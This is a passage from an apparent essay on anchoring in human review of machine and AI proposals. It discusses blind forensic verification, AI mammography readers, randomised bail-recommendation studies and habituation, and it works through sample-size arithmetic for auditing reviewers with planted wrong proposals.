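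*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind review at a laboratory in Houston. A second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. For about one case a month, the laboratory hides them, and the two examiners talk if their conclusions differ. Their conclusions differed in 8 of 40 cases, and they reached agreement each time without a third examiner. Nobody reported how often examiners disagreed when the second could see the notes, so these figures don't show how many disagreements informed review would have hidden. One examiner may also have given way to the other in some of the cases where they reached agreement.

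The clinic could also use two-step review and lock the first judgments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists recording a judgment before seeing the proposal as a condition for effective human review, and suggests tracking the share of decisions with such a record. In the invented clinic, a reviewer who can no longer skip examinations needs 25 more hours per 1,000 cases, but the veterinary radiologists took about as long under either procedure. If the clinic uses the locked judgment to trigger a discussion, reviewers can't quietly withdraw their objections after seeing the proposal.

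AI systems can also serve as blind second readers, which saves human reading time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's mammography system. In the simulation, this cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When 12 sites ran the system on new cases without using its results, its threshold for flagging a case as suspicious needed recalibrating.

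*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated another division of labour, in which the AI handled the images it was confident were normal and sent the rest to a radiologist without showing its classification. As a safety net, the AI issued a warning for images it was confident were suspicious. The radiologist still judges the difficult images blind, but nobody assesses the ones the AI dismisses.

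Radiologists who use AI can outperform those who don't, even if the AI influences them. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, without a higher recall rate. The study covered 463,094 women, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because the study compared AI support only with no AI, it can't show whether radiologists would have done better by recording their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

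### Measuring anchoring in a running process

In the invented clinic, we know how often reviewers adopt proposals unexamined. A real clinic has to measure this, and the rate at which its reviewers reject proposals is a poor guide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing that rate with the proposer's error rate, on the grounds that a reviewer who never overrules a fallible machine isn't reviewing. The comparison can identify a reviewer who accepts everything, but it can mislead in less extreme cases. In the invented clinic, the informed reviewer rejects 11.2% of proposals, close to the 10% that are wrong, while the blind reviewer rejects 16%. The informed reviewer looks better calibrated but misses 21 more errors than the blind reviewer.

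Random assignment gives a better answer. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used it in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail. The judge saw a risk-assessment program's recommendation in a random subset of the 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

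Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody knows what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released without it. A bank has the same problem when it rejects loan applicants, since it never learns which of them would have repaid. Randomisation makes a comparison possible because the two groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would not offend if released without cash bail. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, more of them must have received cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

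Assigning individual cases at random can understate anchoring if reviewers' habits change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They split the full effect of assistance into two parts:

full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

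The immediate effect is the change when reviewers first see proposals, and the habituation effect is the further change after repeated exposure. Suppose reviewers adopt 10% of proposals unexamined at first and 30% after seeing proposals for every case. Their detection of wrong proposals falls from 70% to 63% immediately and eventually to 49%, a full effect of 21 percentage points. In an experiment that decides by coin toss which cases come with a proposal, reviewers see proposals for only about half of their cases. If their adoption rate settles at 20%, their detection rate is 56%, and the experiment would find an effect of only 14 points.

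Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning reviewers instead. Some always see proposals, some never do, some start at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. The reviewers who stop show whether months of assistance have changed how well people judge without it. This design needs at least two reviewers for every time period, so a five-month trial needs at least ten. For a small team, they suggest considering a simpler design in which each reviewer always or never sees proposals. A language model called afresh for each case doesn't build up habits, so an organisation can assign each case individually to be reviewed with or without a proposal, or run it both ways.

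To measure how often reviewers detect errors, the clinic also needs proposals it knows are wrong. It can insert some at a set rate, show them to informed reviewers, and withhold them from blind reviewers. A blind reviewer detects the error by giving an answer that differs from the hidden proposal. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted proposals and remove them before anyone acts on them.

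The Houston laboratory shows that such a programme is practical, although it inserts test cases with known answers rather than wrong proposals. By 2018, it aimed for test cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. It submitted 973 between 2015 and 2018, and the analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. The analysts knew that the 40 firearms verifications were tests, but they recognised only 51 of the other 861. They recognised some by the neat handwriting on the forms, and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it.

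Most sections needed few supplies, but the toxicology section spent $28,901 on its samples in 2018. Hundl and colleagues estimate that the programme needs at least two full-time staff. Planting proposals in software would avoid much of this work, though someone would still have to find convincing errors.

The test should be secret because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason that open tests may overstate accuracy. The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones. Past mistakes by the same proposer are a good source, since GPT-4.1 resisted random wrong labels much better than another model's real mistakes. Planting many errors can still make reviewers more alert. If 1% of ordinary proposals are wrong, replacing 5% of proposals with errors raises the share of wrong ones to about 6%.

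### How many wrong proposals the audit needs

Suppose the clinic wants to detect a difference between 70% detection in blind review and 49% in informed review. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of wrong proposals in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.49 × 0.51] / (0.70 − 0.49)² ≈ 82

The clinic therefore needs 164 wrong proposals in all, or about 3,280 cases if it plants errors in 5% of them. A 90% chance of detecting the difference would require 110 wrong proposals per group. Smaller effects require far more data. If informed reviewers adopt only 10% of proposals unexamined, detection of wrong proposals falls from 70% to 63%, and each group needs 710 of them.

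The clinic needs about 1,353 correct proposals per group to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 10% and 7%. The 3,280 cases would supply enough, as long as someone can establish afterwards which proposals were correct.

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent. If the clinic assigns whole reviewers to each group, it must allow for some being consistently better than others by multiplying *n* by

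1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of wrong proposals each reviewer receives and *r* is the correlation between the same reviewer's results. With ten wrong proposals per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so each group needs about 119 wrong proposals and 12 reviewers. Giving each reviewer 40 wrong proposals would reduce the number of reviewers to about 7 per group, but would require more than twice as many wrong proposals.

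A small department may take years to collect that much data. Houston's toxicology section received 14 test cases a month in 2018, so it would have needed about a year to collect 164. The firearms section, at one blind verification a month, would need nearly 14 years.
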